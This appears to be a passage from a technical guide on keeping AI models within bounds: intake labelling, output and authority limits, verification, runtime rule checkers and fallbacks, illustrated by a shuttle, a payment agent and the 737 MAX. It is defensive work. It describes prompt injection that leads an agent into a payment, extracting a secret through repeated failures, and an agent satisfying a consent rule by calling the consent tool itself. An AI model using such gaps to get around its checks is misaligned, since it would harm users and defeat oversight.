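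The completion rates are also rough. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, and the people who ran the comparison had a rival design. But *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a similar drop in completed tasks for a different design, tested on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. In Garby and colleagues' tests, turning on the design's policies cut the completed tasks from 15 of 21 to 8, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Many useful tasks, such as paying an invoice, require untrusted data to influence a sensitive action.

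### Later designs and their limits

Labels protect data only where the software tracks them correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In one example, a program sets a marker to "rich" and clears it only if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL labels the marker secret when the program clears it. If the balance is high, the program doesn't change the marker, so it stays public, and an email that depends on it can reveal that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so an attacker who causes repeated failures could extract a secret one bit at a time.

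FIDES, another design from 2025, has a mathematical proof that untrusted data cannot influence protected actions, but the proof covers only one fixed way of running an agent. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and proved a similar guarantee for every program written in it. A computer has checked their proof, which applies to the same interpreter that runs the agent.

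Randori completes more tasks because its planner can *endorse* a value, or declare that the program may trust it despite its source. The planner does this before it sees any outside data, so injected text cannot influence what it endorses. With MiMo-v2.5, removing endorsement lowered task completion from 65 to 54 percent. However, the planner can still endorse too many values, and the proof does not prevent this.

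*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) builds the labels into the language model itself to suppress instructions from the least trusted sources while keeping useful information from the more trusted ones. This could make the model harder to fool, but the separation then depends on learned behaviour, which the intake layer was meant to avoid relying on. The design also assumes that attackers cannot change how the application assigns the labels.

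Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A policy that blocked every payment based on a file would also block legitimate ones. A label records only the source, so someone would have to look at the payment itself to tell them apart.

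## Limit what the model can output, how long it takes and how much it controls

Once data pass the intake layer, the model can run within the limits of bounded inference. Something outside the model has to enforce each limit, because instructing a model to keep its answers short or its speeds low doesn't guarantee that it will. The shuttle and the payment agent might have the following limits.

| Limit | Shuttle | Payment agent | What enforces it |
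|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One speed from 0 to 8 m/s and one steering angle up to 20° either way | One approved payee, one amount, one invoice number | The code that reads or generates the answer |
| Time | An answer within 0.1 seconds | An answer within two minutes | A timer outside the model |
| Resources | A fixed share of memory and processor time | 20 tool calls per invoice | The operating system, or the program that runs the agent |
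| Authority | No direct connection to the motor or brakes, and at most 2° of steering change per command | Can draft payments but not change bank details | Wiring and access permissions |

### Output

A *typed command* has a fixed set of fields, each with a permitted kind of value. The shuttle's command has two numbers, so the receiving code can reject text or a missing field. The type should also define what the numbers mean. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that an interface must define units, coordinate systems and how long a value remains valid, as well as the format. If the model's developers treat left as positive and the steering software treats it as negative, steering commands will turn the shuttle the wrong way even though they are within range.

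*Clipping* replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest permitted one, so under an 8 m/s limit, a proposed 9 m/s becomes 8 m/s. It seems better to clip only small excesses of speed and reject all other out-of-range values. A model that proposes 300 m/s is malfunctioning, and clipping would hide the fault by turning the proposal into an ordinary command. If the model proposes 30° of steering to get around a cyclist and clipping reduces it to 20°, the shuttle may hit the cyclist. Clipping should come before the rule checker, so that the checker tests the command the shuttle will carry out.

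Designers can limit what a language model outputs with *constrained decoding*. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software chooses one. Before the software chooses, constrained decoding removes every token that could not lead to a permitted answer. If the approved payees are Baker and Banks and the model has written "Ba", only "ker" and "nks" remain.

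A finished answer then always has the right form, but one that reaches the length limit may be incomplete. The method also forces the agent to choose from the permitted answers, so if an invoice comes from an unknown supplier and the list includes only approved ones, the agent will name an approved supplier anyway. The list therefore needs an option such as "none of these".

### Time and resources

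For the shuttle, a timer starts when the model receives a set of readings, and the system discards any answer that takes longer than 0.1 seconds. The system also numbers each set, so that a late answer to one cannot be mistaken for a prompt answer to the next. Designers might prefer the shuttle to wait for one more answer instead of braking at the first missed deadline. This would add another 0.1 seconds, so the rule checker would have to require 12.8 metres of clear road instead of 12.

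A *watchdog* handles the case where the whole program freezes, including its timers. It is a simple, separate circuit that counts down and triggers the fallback at zero unless the software restarts the count. Only a valid new command should restart the count. If a background task could restart it, the watchdog would not trigger the fallback when the model froze but that task kept running.

Image networks usually perform about the same number of calculations for every image, so their response times vary little. A language model takes longer the more it writes, so its deadline should come with a cap on output tokens.

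Resource limits cap memory, processor time, tool calls and spending. They stop an agent from retrying a failed step indefinitely, and together with isolation they keep a model under heavy load from slowing the rule checker. But an agent that hits its cap may leave a job half done, with a payment sent and no record of it. The program that runs the agent should therefore check before each step that enough of the budget remains to finish or undo that step.

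### Authority and the Boeing 737 MAX

Limits on authority determine which actuators or tools a model can use, and how much it can do with them. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a limit can fail. The software involved, MCAS, was conventional, but a designer could easily make the same mistakes with an AI model.

According to FAA (2022), the MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and sit higher and farther forward. In a few unusual situations, such as the approach to a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high.

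According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°, and only at higher speeds. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near stalls at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and more than quadrupled the maximum, to 2.5°. Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the new version, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

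MCAS's 2.5° limit applied to each activation, and nothing limited the total. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of its current position. Pilots could move it back with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor's angle-of-attack reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. If the pilots recovered only 2° after each 2.5° command, the stabiliser would be 5° out of position after ten rounds.

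Boeing's engineers had discussed this possibility after a test pilot found in June 2016 that MCAS kept countering his adjustments. One asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim." At a review meeting that month, Boeing decided against a redesign. It had classed an unwanted activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Because of that classification, its simulator tests covered neither the full 2.5° nor repeated activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

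In October 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to activate more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. Another 157 died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March, after bad data from one sensor again triggered repeated commands. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

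The FAA required three main changes to MCAS:

- It compares both sensors and does not act on them if they differ by more than 5.5°.
- It activates once when the angle of attack is high, and again only after the angle has returned to a low value.
- It stops moving the stabiliser at a point where the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.

The cap on position is the most useful precedent for an AI model because it limits the harm from bad commands whatever their cause, while comparing sensors protects against only one cause. The shuttle also needs a cap on its steering angle, in addition to the limit on each change. If the model issues ten commands a second and each can change the steering by 2°, the wheels can go from straight ahead to 20° in one second. Similarly, an agent's spending total should persist through a restart, or the agent could regain its full budget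 by crashing.

### Proving an output limit in advance

Clipping restricts a network's output while the network is running. *Neural-network verification* can prove beforehand that every input in a stated region leads to an output in a permitted set. Testing cannot prove this, because even a small region contains too many inputs to try.

Take a tiny network that slows the shuttle as it drifts from the centre of its lane. Its input x is the drift in metres, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). It has two *ReLU* units, which output zero in place of any negative number:

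a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

speed = 8 − 2a − 2b

Engineers want to prove that the speed always stays between 5 and 8 m/s. *Interval arithmetic* carries the whole range of inputs through the network at once. Since x lies between −1 and 1, both a and b lie between 0 and 1. The lowest possible speed therefore appears to be 8 − 2 − 2 = 4 m/s, which is below 5, so the proof fails.

But the speed can never be 4. The calculation allowed a and b to equal 1 at the same time, which would put the shuttle on both sides of the lane. Splitting the region at x = 0 fixes this. When x is between −1 and 0, a is 0 and b is at most 1, so the speed is between 6 and 8. The same holds on the other side with a and b exchanged. The two cases cover every input, so they prove the limit.

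*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that each ReLU unit can double the number of cases a verifier must check. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools therefore calculate tighter bounds than simple intervals give, and split units into cases only when necessary.

### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

The best-known early success in proving properties of neural networks involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its prototype used 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. Engineers wanted to prove, for example, that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that could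 check such properties on networks ten times as large as earlier methods could. Some checks took days, and others never finished.

An annual competition tracks progress since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tools now get about two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem. The winning tool found proofs for 1,982 of the 3,373 problems in the main track and counterexamples for 1,182, leaving 6 percent unsettled. Two researchers built the runner-up in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it settled 3,108 problems.

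The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters (numerical weights), about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But size is only a rough guide to difficulty. The problems for that classifier ranged from altering a single pixel to altering the whole image, and larger regions are usually harder to verify. The type of network also matters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two vision transformers (image models related to language models) that researchers had made small enough to try verifying. They had two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

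Many competition problems are about *robustness*, meaning that small changes to a particular image do not change the answer. Others are closer to the limits in this section. One set is about whether a network that plans a power grid keeps generators and voltages within their limits. Another, from Collins Aerospace, is about whether the estimated remaining life of a component stays in the expected range for given sensor readings.

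The 2026 competition also introduced a specification format that can compare two runs of the same network, whereas Schneider's monitors check only one run at a time. For a small loan-scoring network, a verifier could try to prove that changing only the applicant's ethnicity never changes the answer. Such a proof would not rule out discrimination through the applicant's postcode.

Robustness results for images are still far from high assurance. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to be easy to verify on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. One network classified 84 percent of unaltered images correctly. When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, a leading verifier could prove that the network's answer would stay correct for only 66 percent of images. For a similar network trained and tested with changes of up to 8 steps, it could prove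 this for 35 percent.

A more basic problem is how to state the property to be verified. Engineers can define "every drift from −1 to 1 metre", but nobody can write down the pixel values of every possible image of a pedestrian. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* therefore recommends verifying selected parts of a system, where engineers can state exactly what counts as correct. For the shuttle, these could include a small network that chooses a speed from a few measurements, but not the network that finds pedestrians.

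The proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The winning tool had one result marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so an output just inside a limit could cross it in use. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit.

When the limit is a fixed range, such as 0 to 8 m/s, clipping is simpler than verification and works for a network of any size. Verification is more useful when the right limit depends on the input, or when a correction during operation would come too late.

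### Conformal prediction

For networks too large to verify, *conformal prediction* offers a statistical limit. It adds a margin to a model's estimate and promises how often the resulting range will contain the true value. To set the margin, engineers run the trained model on n new examples with known answers, called the calibration set, and sort its errors from smallest to largest. If they can accept a failure rate of α, they use the error in position

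k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Suppose the shuttle's model estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle. Engineers calibrate it on 999 images and accept a failure rate of 1 percent, so k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 1.5 metres, an estimate of 20 metres becomes a range from 18.5 to 21.5 metres. The rule checker can then use the cautious end of that range, 18.5 metres.

The true distance will fall within such a range at least 99 percent of the time, however poor the model is, because a worse model gets a wider margin. This guarantee assumes that the new image and the calibration images are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. Fog, a new camera or a different street can break this assumption.

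The guarantee also holds only on average across all images. If a tenth of the images are taken at dusk, the range could be right in every daytime image and wrong in one dusk image out of ten, and the overall rate would still be 99 percent. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and dusk, but then each condition needs enough examples of its own. Errors also tend to occur in consecutive images, since a model that misjudges a distance in one image will probably misjudge it in the next.

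Stricter guarantees need much more data. When k is larger than n, the calibration set has no kth error, so the only safe range is unlimited. Guaranteeing a failure rate of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 calibration examples, and one in a billion requires nearly a billion. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar difficulty with testing.

Conformal prediction also lets a model *abstain*, or decline to answer. For labels, the method produces a set of possible labels instead of a range. The model can report "pedestrian" if that is the only label in the set. If the set also contains "mailbox", the model can report "unknown", and the shuttle can slow down.

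However, the guarantee covers all images, including those on which the model abstains. Suppose the set omits the true label for ten of 1,000 images, and the model abstains on 600. If all ten failures are among the 400 answers it gives, its error rate on those answers is 2.5 percent, not 1 percent. Designers should measure that rate separately because the shuttle acts on the answers.

### When a permitted output is still wrong

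Output limits that check only the command can allow one that is wrong for the situation. For example, a proposal to continue straight ahead at 8 m/s has the right type, falls within range and is well within the model's authority, so these limits would allow it at a red light as well as on a clear road. Likewise, a payment of €4,200 to an approved supplier can pass every limit even if the company paid the same invoice last week.

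## Check each proposed action against explicit rules

The rule checker compares each proposed action with the local model of the world, so it can distinguish a red light from a clear road, which a fixed output limit cannot do. We assume for now that this model is correct and up to date, so only the rules and the checker's reasoning can be at fault.

### Stopping and following

The shuttle's simplest rule is the stopping rule. At 8 m/s, the brakes' delay and the braking distance add up to

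8 × 0.3 + 8² / (2 × 4) = 2.4 + 8 = 10.4 metres

The checker does this sum for each proposal and compares the result with the distance to the nearest obstacle in the shuttle's path. If the shuttle is travelling at 4 m/s with 6 metres clear and the model proposes 8 m/s, the proposal fails. The highest speed the checker could substitute is about 5.8 m/s.

A moving car ahead also needs some distance to stop, so the shuttle can follow it more closely than it could approach a wall. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, has a formula for this gap. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a design for adapting driving limits to the conditions, uses it in this form, before adding a margin for poor visibility:

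gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − v_L² / (2b_L)

- v is the speed of the vehicle behind, and v_L is the speed of the one in front.
- ρ is the response time of the vehicle behind.
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking it can count on afterwards.
- b_L is the hardest the vehicle in front might brake.

If a and v_L are zero, the formula reduces to the stopping rule. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, says the formula is conservative because of its response time and its assumption that the vehicle behind brakes weakly.

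The formula is exact, but how well it protects the shuttle depends on the values the designers choose. Suppose the shuttle and the car ahead are both travelling at 8 m/s, the shuttle might accelerate at 1 m/s² before it responds, and the car can brake at 8 m/s². The gap must then be about 7.1 metres. If the designers assume the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the required gap falls to 3.1 metres, and the shuttle could hit a car that brakes harder than they assumed.

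*VLM-CASE* changes some of those numbers during the drive. It lowers b on slippery roads and increases its visibility margin with speed. If poor grip limited the shuttle's braking to 2.9 m/s², its stopping distance would rise from 10.4 to about 13.4 metres.

If RSS set only a following distance, the shuttle could not pass a parked van. So RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance, and counts a situation as dangerous only if both distances are too short, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains. Each rule pairs a condition with a "proper response" that keeps the vehicle safe if the condition holds. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies the rules to air taxis and notes that they guarantee nothing about traffic flow.

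### Monitors and shields

Other rules govern the order of events. For example, once the shuttle's doors open, it must not move until they have closed. Engineers can write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Software then turns the door rule into a two-state monitor, like Schneider's for reading files and sending messages. The shuttle's monitor blocks any speed above zero while the doors are open.

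A monitor that checks only the next step can act too late. Suppose a toy shuttle moves 0, 1 or 2 squares per turn and can change its speed by at most 1 per turn. It is moving at speed 2, with two free squares between it and a wall. If it holds its speed, it moves two squares without hitting anything, so the monitor allows the move. On the next turn it can slow only to 1, so it hits the wall.

A *shield* avoids this by working backwards from the crash before the shuttle ever moves:

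1. Engineers list every possible state, the actions available in it, and what other road users might do.
2. Software marks the states that break the rule.
3. It also marks any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
4. On the road, the shield blocks every action that could lead to a marked state.

In the toy example, "speed 2 with no free squares" is a marked state. The shield therefore blocks the shuttle from holding speed 2 when it is two squares from the wall, so the shuttle slows to speed 1 while it can still stop.

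The number of states grows very quickly with the number of road users. If ten road users could each be in any of 1,000 positions, there would be 10³⁰ combinations, so designers have to simplify. A shield also needs a model of what each action does, and Bensalem and colleagues argue that the environments of language-model agents don't meet this requirement. Engineers can describe what happens when a shuttle brakes, but they can't list everything that a computer command might do.

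### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* handles continuous movement without dividing it into squares. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The checker then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. At zero it can't shrink at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

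Suppose the shuttle must stay at least 2 metres from a fixed obstacle. If d is its distance from the obstacle, then h = d − 2. At speed v, h falls by v metres per second, so the inequality becomes

v ≤ γ(d − 2)

With γ at 0.5 per second, the speed limit is 8 m/s at 18 metres, 4 m/s at 10 metres and zero at 2 metres. If the model proposes 3 m/s at 10 metres, the checker allows it, but it would reduce a proposed 7 m/s to 4 m/s, the closest permitted value. Passengers would feel a gradual slowdown instead of a late stop.

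The value of γ has to suit the brakes. As the shuttle follows the falling limit from 8 m/s, it must slow at γ × v, or 4 m/s², which is the most its brakes can do. With γ at 1, it could stay at 8 m/s until it was 10 metres away, but then it would have to brake at 8 m/s².

This simple version also ignores the 0.3-second delay and assumes that obstacles don't appear suddenly. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the limit drops to 4 m/s while the shuttle is still moving at 8 m/s. A better version subtracts the whole stopping distance from h, which builds the stopping rule into the barrier. Even this version can fail if the road is icier than its equations assume. Bensalem and colleagues warn that these guarantees weaken when assumptions about the environment no longer hold.

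### Rules for tool calls

A checker can intercept each of an agent's tool calls before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and a response. For the payment agent, the trigger could be a bank transfer, the check could be whether the amount exceeds €10,000 without an unused approval, and the response could be to ask a person. A rule can also stop the agent or run a preset action. Another possible response is to have the language model examine its own plan, but this returns the decision to the model the rule was meant to guard against.

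Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. Their published counts show that it tried to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, and human inspectors let 58 of those run because they looked harmless. Many of the unflagged programs lacked the fault the instruction had asked for. But for one kind of information leak, the rules flagged only three of 25 programs.

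In a simulation, explicit rules prevented every hazardous action by a household robot, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. One rule, which allowed the robot to pour liquid only into things on a list, such as houseplants, covered 96 dangerous scenarios. Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds.

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced, enforces the order of calls and compares them with stored records. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent about an order. The agent may open the order only if it has already looked up the customer, the lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C works in four steps:

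1. The language model begins to write a tool call.
2. The software fetches the facts that the rules need, such as the order's owner.
3. A *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, checks whether the call leaves any way to comply with the rules.
4. If it doesn't, the software makes the model write a different call, and reports an error after too many failures.

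Kamath and colleagues compared several guards on 115 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B.

| Guard | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% |
| DynaGuard, a language model acting as judge | 77% | 10% |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% |

Agent-C also reached 100 percent compliance with stronger models. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the shop's policy in 93 percent of runs and an airline's policy in 70 percent. But AgentSpec completed more of the airline tasks than Agent-C when both used Qwen3-32B, 39 percent against 36.

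The perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because the test measured compliance with the same policies that Agent-C enforces. The score shows that the enforcement works, but not that the policies are adequate. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules for the comparison. Their deliberate attacks caused no harm with Agent-C, but they ran only 17 for each business. Even if those were a random sample, zero harmful outcomes in 17 attacks would be compatible with a true rate of harm as high as 16 percent.

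Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the records it checks. In a real company, a clerk could pay an invoice just after Agent-C had confirmed that it was unpaid. Another weakness is that the agent itself can call the tool that records a customer's consent. A model that called this tool without asking the customer would presumably satisfy the rule.

### When a language model writes or applies the rules

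Writing rules by hand takes time, so several designs use a language model to write them. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to turn a request such as "do not email anyone outside the company" into a short program and a list of conditions the program must meet. After the program is tested, a verifier tries to prove that it meets the conditions for every permitted input. The program then checks each of the agent's actions.

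In tests with four kinds of attack, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate from about 50 percent or more to zero on all four models. A language model that judged each action also reduced it to zero, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash the agent completed only 40 percent of its tasks, compared with 63 percent under VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the formal proof. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that the proof stopped any attacks, though the proof could matter in cases the benchmark doesn't cover.

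The proof also doesn't cover two steps that rely on a language model. One call to a model writes the conditions, so a person has to confirm that they match the request. Another extracts the program's inputs from the agent's text. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions, the text gives one email recipient's address but only the name of the other, "Dona Jhonson". The expected output includes dona@example.com, which appears nowhere in the text. A proven program could approve that address while the agent sent the message to a different one.

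*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extracts temporal-logic rules from policy documents. For each action, it retrieves the relevant rules, uses language models and other tools to decide which facts are true, and checks the rules against those facts. Each rule has a learned weight. The system compares the total weight of the rules satisfied if the agent acts with the total if it doesn't, and blocks the action if acting scores too low.

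Chen and colleagues introduced the weights because treating every extracted rule as absolute can cause many false alarms. On about 3,000 recorded agent runs, ShieldAgent identified 90 percent of the violated rules and raised false alarms in 4.8 percent of safe cases. It was less effective when advising a working agent. The share of successful tasks that complied with policy ranged from 51 percent on the software site GitLab (23 percent without a guard) to 81 percent on a map service (68 percent without a guard).

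### From fixed rules to human judgement

*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) combines several kinds of check in tiers and runs the most predictable first. A case goes to the next tier only if the rules require it or the current tier can't settle it.

| Tier | Method | Attacks blocked in the test | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed rules about the action and its target | 43 | Under 1 millisecond |
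| 1 | Patterns for known attacks, and a small trained classifier | 163 | 1.9 seconds |
| 2 | A separate language model | 73 | 2.1 seconds |
| 3 | A person, with refusal after five minutes without an answer | 1 | Depends on the person |

Because the fixed rules are checked first, an attacker cannot get a forbidden action approved by persuading the language model. The language model in tier 2 receives only the proposed action, not the conversation that led to it, which gives an attacker less room to mislead it. If any tier crashes, the system blocks the action.

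The order doesn't help if even one tier 0 rule allows too much, because any action it permits takes effect at once and skips every later check. Fokou counts tiers 0 and 1 as deterministic and credits them with 74 percent of the blocked attacks. However, tier 1 includes a learned classifier, which can be wrong even though it always gives the same answer for the same input.

Fokou sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the checks, so that the test didn't rely on the agent's good behaviour. The default settings blocked 277 of them and let all 50 legitimate actions through. The strictest settings blocked all 280 but also blocked 18 legitimate actions. Most of these false blocks came from the classifier, which was trained on malicious text rather than agents' actions. The default settings avoid them by sending seven kinds of action, including emails and file deletions, to the language model instead.

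These results are probably optimistic, because early runs exposed gaps in the rules that Fokou fixed before measuring the final scores. Parallax can also miss harmful scripts that the agent writes itself, because it checks the command that starts a script but doesn't analyse what the script does.

### Missing and conflicting rules

A checker can apply every rule correctly and still allow harm that no rule covers. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for AgentSpec, one rule against heating unsuitable objects did not cover a kettle full of wine. A rule about driving in fog or rain limited the speed only in the fast lane. Another rule was too broad and banned all pouring, even to water a plant. The o1 rules kept a car from breaking the law in five of eight driving scenarios, while the human-written rules did so in all eight.

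Designers need to decide what happens when no rule applies. If the rules list permitted actions, the checker blocks everything else, which is safer but makes the system less useful. A list of forbidden actions interferes less but lets through harmful actions that nobody anticipated. A list of permitted actions seems best where harm would be irreversible, as with payments to new accounts.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose the shuttle is on a railway crossing when the barriers start to close, and a pedestrian is standing just beyond the tracks. One rule requires it to leave the crossing, and another requires it to keep room to stop. There may be no command that satisfies both. Designers can use a solver before deployment to search for situations like this, then prevent them with a rule that applies earlier, as the shuttle's rule for entering crossings does. They need to rank the rules in advance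 for the conflicts that remain.

It is risky to weight rules instead of ranking them. Suppose one rule, with a weight of 2, forbids an agent to disclose customers' addresses, and another, with a weight of 3, requires it to answer every request. Under a scheme like ShieldAgent's, with the threshold at zero, the agent may disclose an address because the rule to answer has the higher weight. No number of minor rules should be able to outweigh a rule that protects against serious harm.

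### The cost of false blocks

False blocks add up, as the intake layer's false alarms do. At ten commands a second, wrongly blocking one in 100,000 would cause a needless intervention about every three hours.

Harmful actions are rare in ordinary use, so most of a guard's blocks can be mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one of them harmful. A guard that catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 4.8 percent of the others would stop about 48 harmless actions a day and one harmful action on most days. The people reviewing those blocks would soon expect every block to be a mistake. Fokou compares this with oversensitive antivirus software, which users learned to switch off.

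The cost also depends on what the checker does after it finds a violation. Miculicich and colleagues tried five responses with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 45% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 12% | 62% |
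| Ask for a new plan, and block the offending call | 0% | 63% |

An explanation helps the agent find a permitted way to finish, but the agent can ignore it unless the action is also blocked. When the shuttle's checker rejects a speed, it can similarly return the highest speed that would pass. The model can then plan a smooth approach instead of repeatedly proposing commands that fail.

### Whether the checker may be learned

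Bloomfield and Rushby rest the safety claim on conventional guards, but some companies that build driverless cars have made a different choice.

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described a separate, AI-based system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo says the system uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and acts as a "hard backstop". The description doesn't specify whether learned components make the final decision or only supply information to fixed rules, and the two designs would need very different safety arguments.

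NVIDIA uses a different arrangement in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The main driving system is an end-to-end model that turns sensor data into driving decisions. A "classical safety stack" runs in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails. This is closer to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, though a "classical" stack might still use learned perception. The product is also a level 2 driver-assistance system, so a human driver must supervise it.

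| | What the company states | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | An independent layer checks every path, and the cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers | Reported crashes of the whole vehicle, but not how often the layer intervenes, misses a danger or blocks a good path |
| NVIDIA | A classical stack keeps the car within defined safety limits | The CLA's five-star Euro NCAP rating, which covers the whole car and does not isolate the classical stack |

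Waymo's driving record is evidence that the complete system works well. It is much weaker evidence that the checker works, because a good driving model with a useless checker could produce the same record. The record is also too short to establish the death rate, because human drivers would have only about two fatal accidents in 200 million miles at the average American rate.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* says that the model that generates paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation", so the checker may share some of that model's mistakes. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo promotes favour a company with its long head start, and that Waymo's experience does not settle the debate over end-to-end systems.

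The case for learning is strongest where no short rule exists, such as for reading a police officer's hand signals or recognizing that a child is about to run into the road. A checker limited to formulas would miss these cases or have to slow the shuttle near every child.

A reasonable compromise is to let a learned checker add restrictions but never remove one. It could slow the shuttle near the child, but the conventional stopping rule would still apply regardless of the checker's output. The checker's authority to brake would also need a limit, because false alarms would delay the shuttle and some could cause danger if it braked in front of other traffic. If the checker missed a hazard, the shuttle would still be at least as well protected as under the conventional rules alone. Engineers could then use learning to prevent more accidents without having to prove how reliable it is, but they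 couldn't count those prevented accidents in the safety claim.

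## Build the fallback and decide when to switch to it

When the rule checker finds no acceptable command, a fallback has to take over the shuttle while there is still room to act. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for conventional control software. Its *decision module* (here, the rule checker) switches control from an unverified *advanced controller* (the model) to a simple, verified *baseline controller* (the fallback).

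*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains the design with a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as possible. The fallback can prevent a collision only if it takes over while the rover's braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The states that meet this condition form the fallback's *recoverable region*. The switch has to hand control to the fallback when the model's next command would take the rover out of that region.

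A state can be safe but unrecoverable. If the shuttle is travelling at 8 m/s and is 5 metres from a wall, it has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in mobile networks, warns that safe states are often mistaken for recoverable ones, and that a monitor that waits for an unrecoverable state always acts too late. The study also requires the fallback to have more authority than the controller it replaces, so that it can undo what that controller did. The shuttle's fallback can brake at 4 m/s², so it meets this requirement if the model can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s².

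### The switch on the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 8 m/s and the switch must decide whether the model can keep control for another 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the model accelerates at 2 m/s² for that whole time. The 8 m/s output limit should prevent this, but the calculation is more robust if it doesn't rely on that limit. The shuttle travels

8 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.81 metres

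and reaches 8.2 m/s. To stop from that speed, it needs

8.2 × 0.3 + 8.2² / (2 × 4) = 2.46 + 8.41 = 10.87 metres

The model may therefore keep control only if at least 11.7 metres are clear, which is about 1.3 metres more than the shuttle's ordinary stopping distance.

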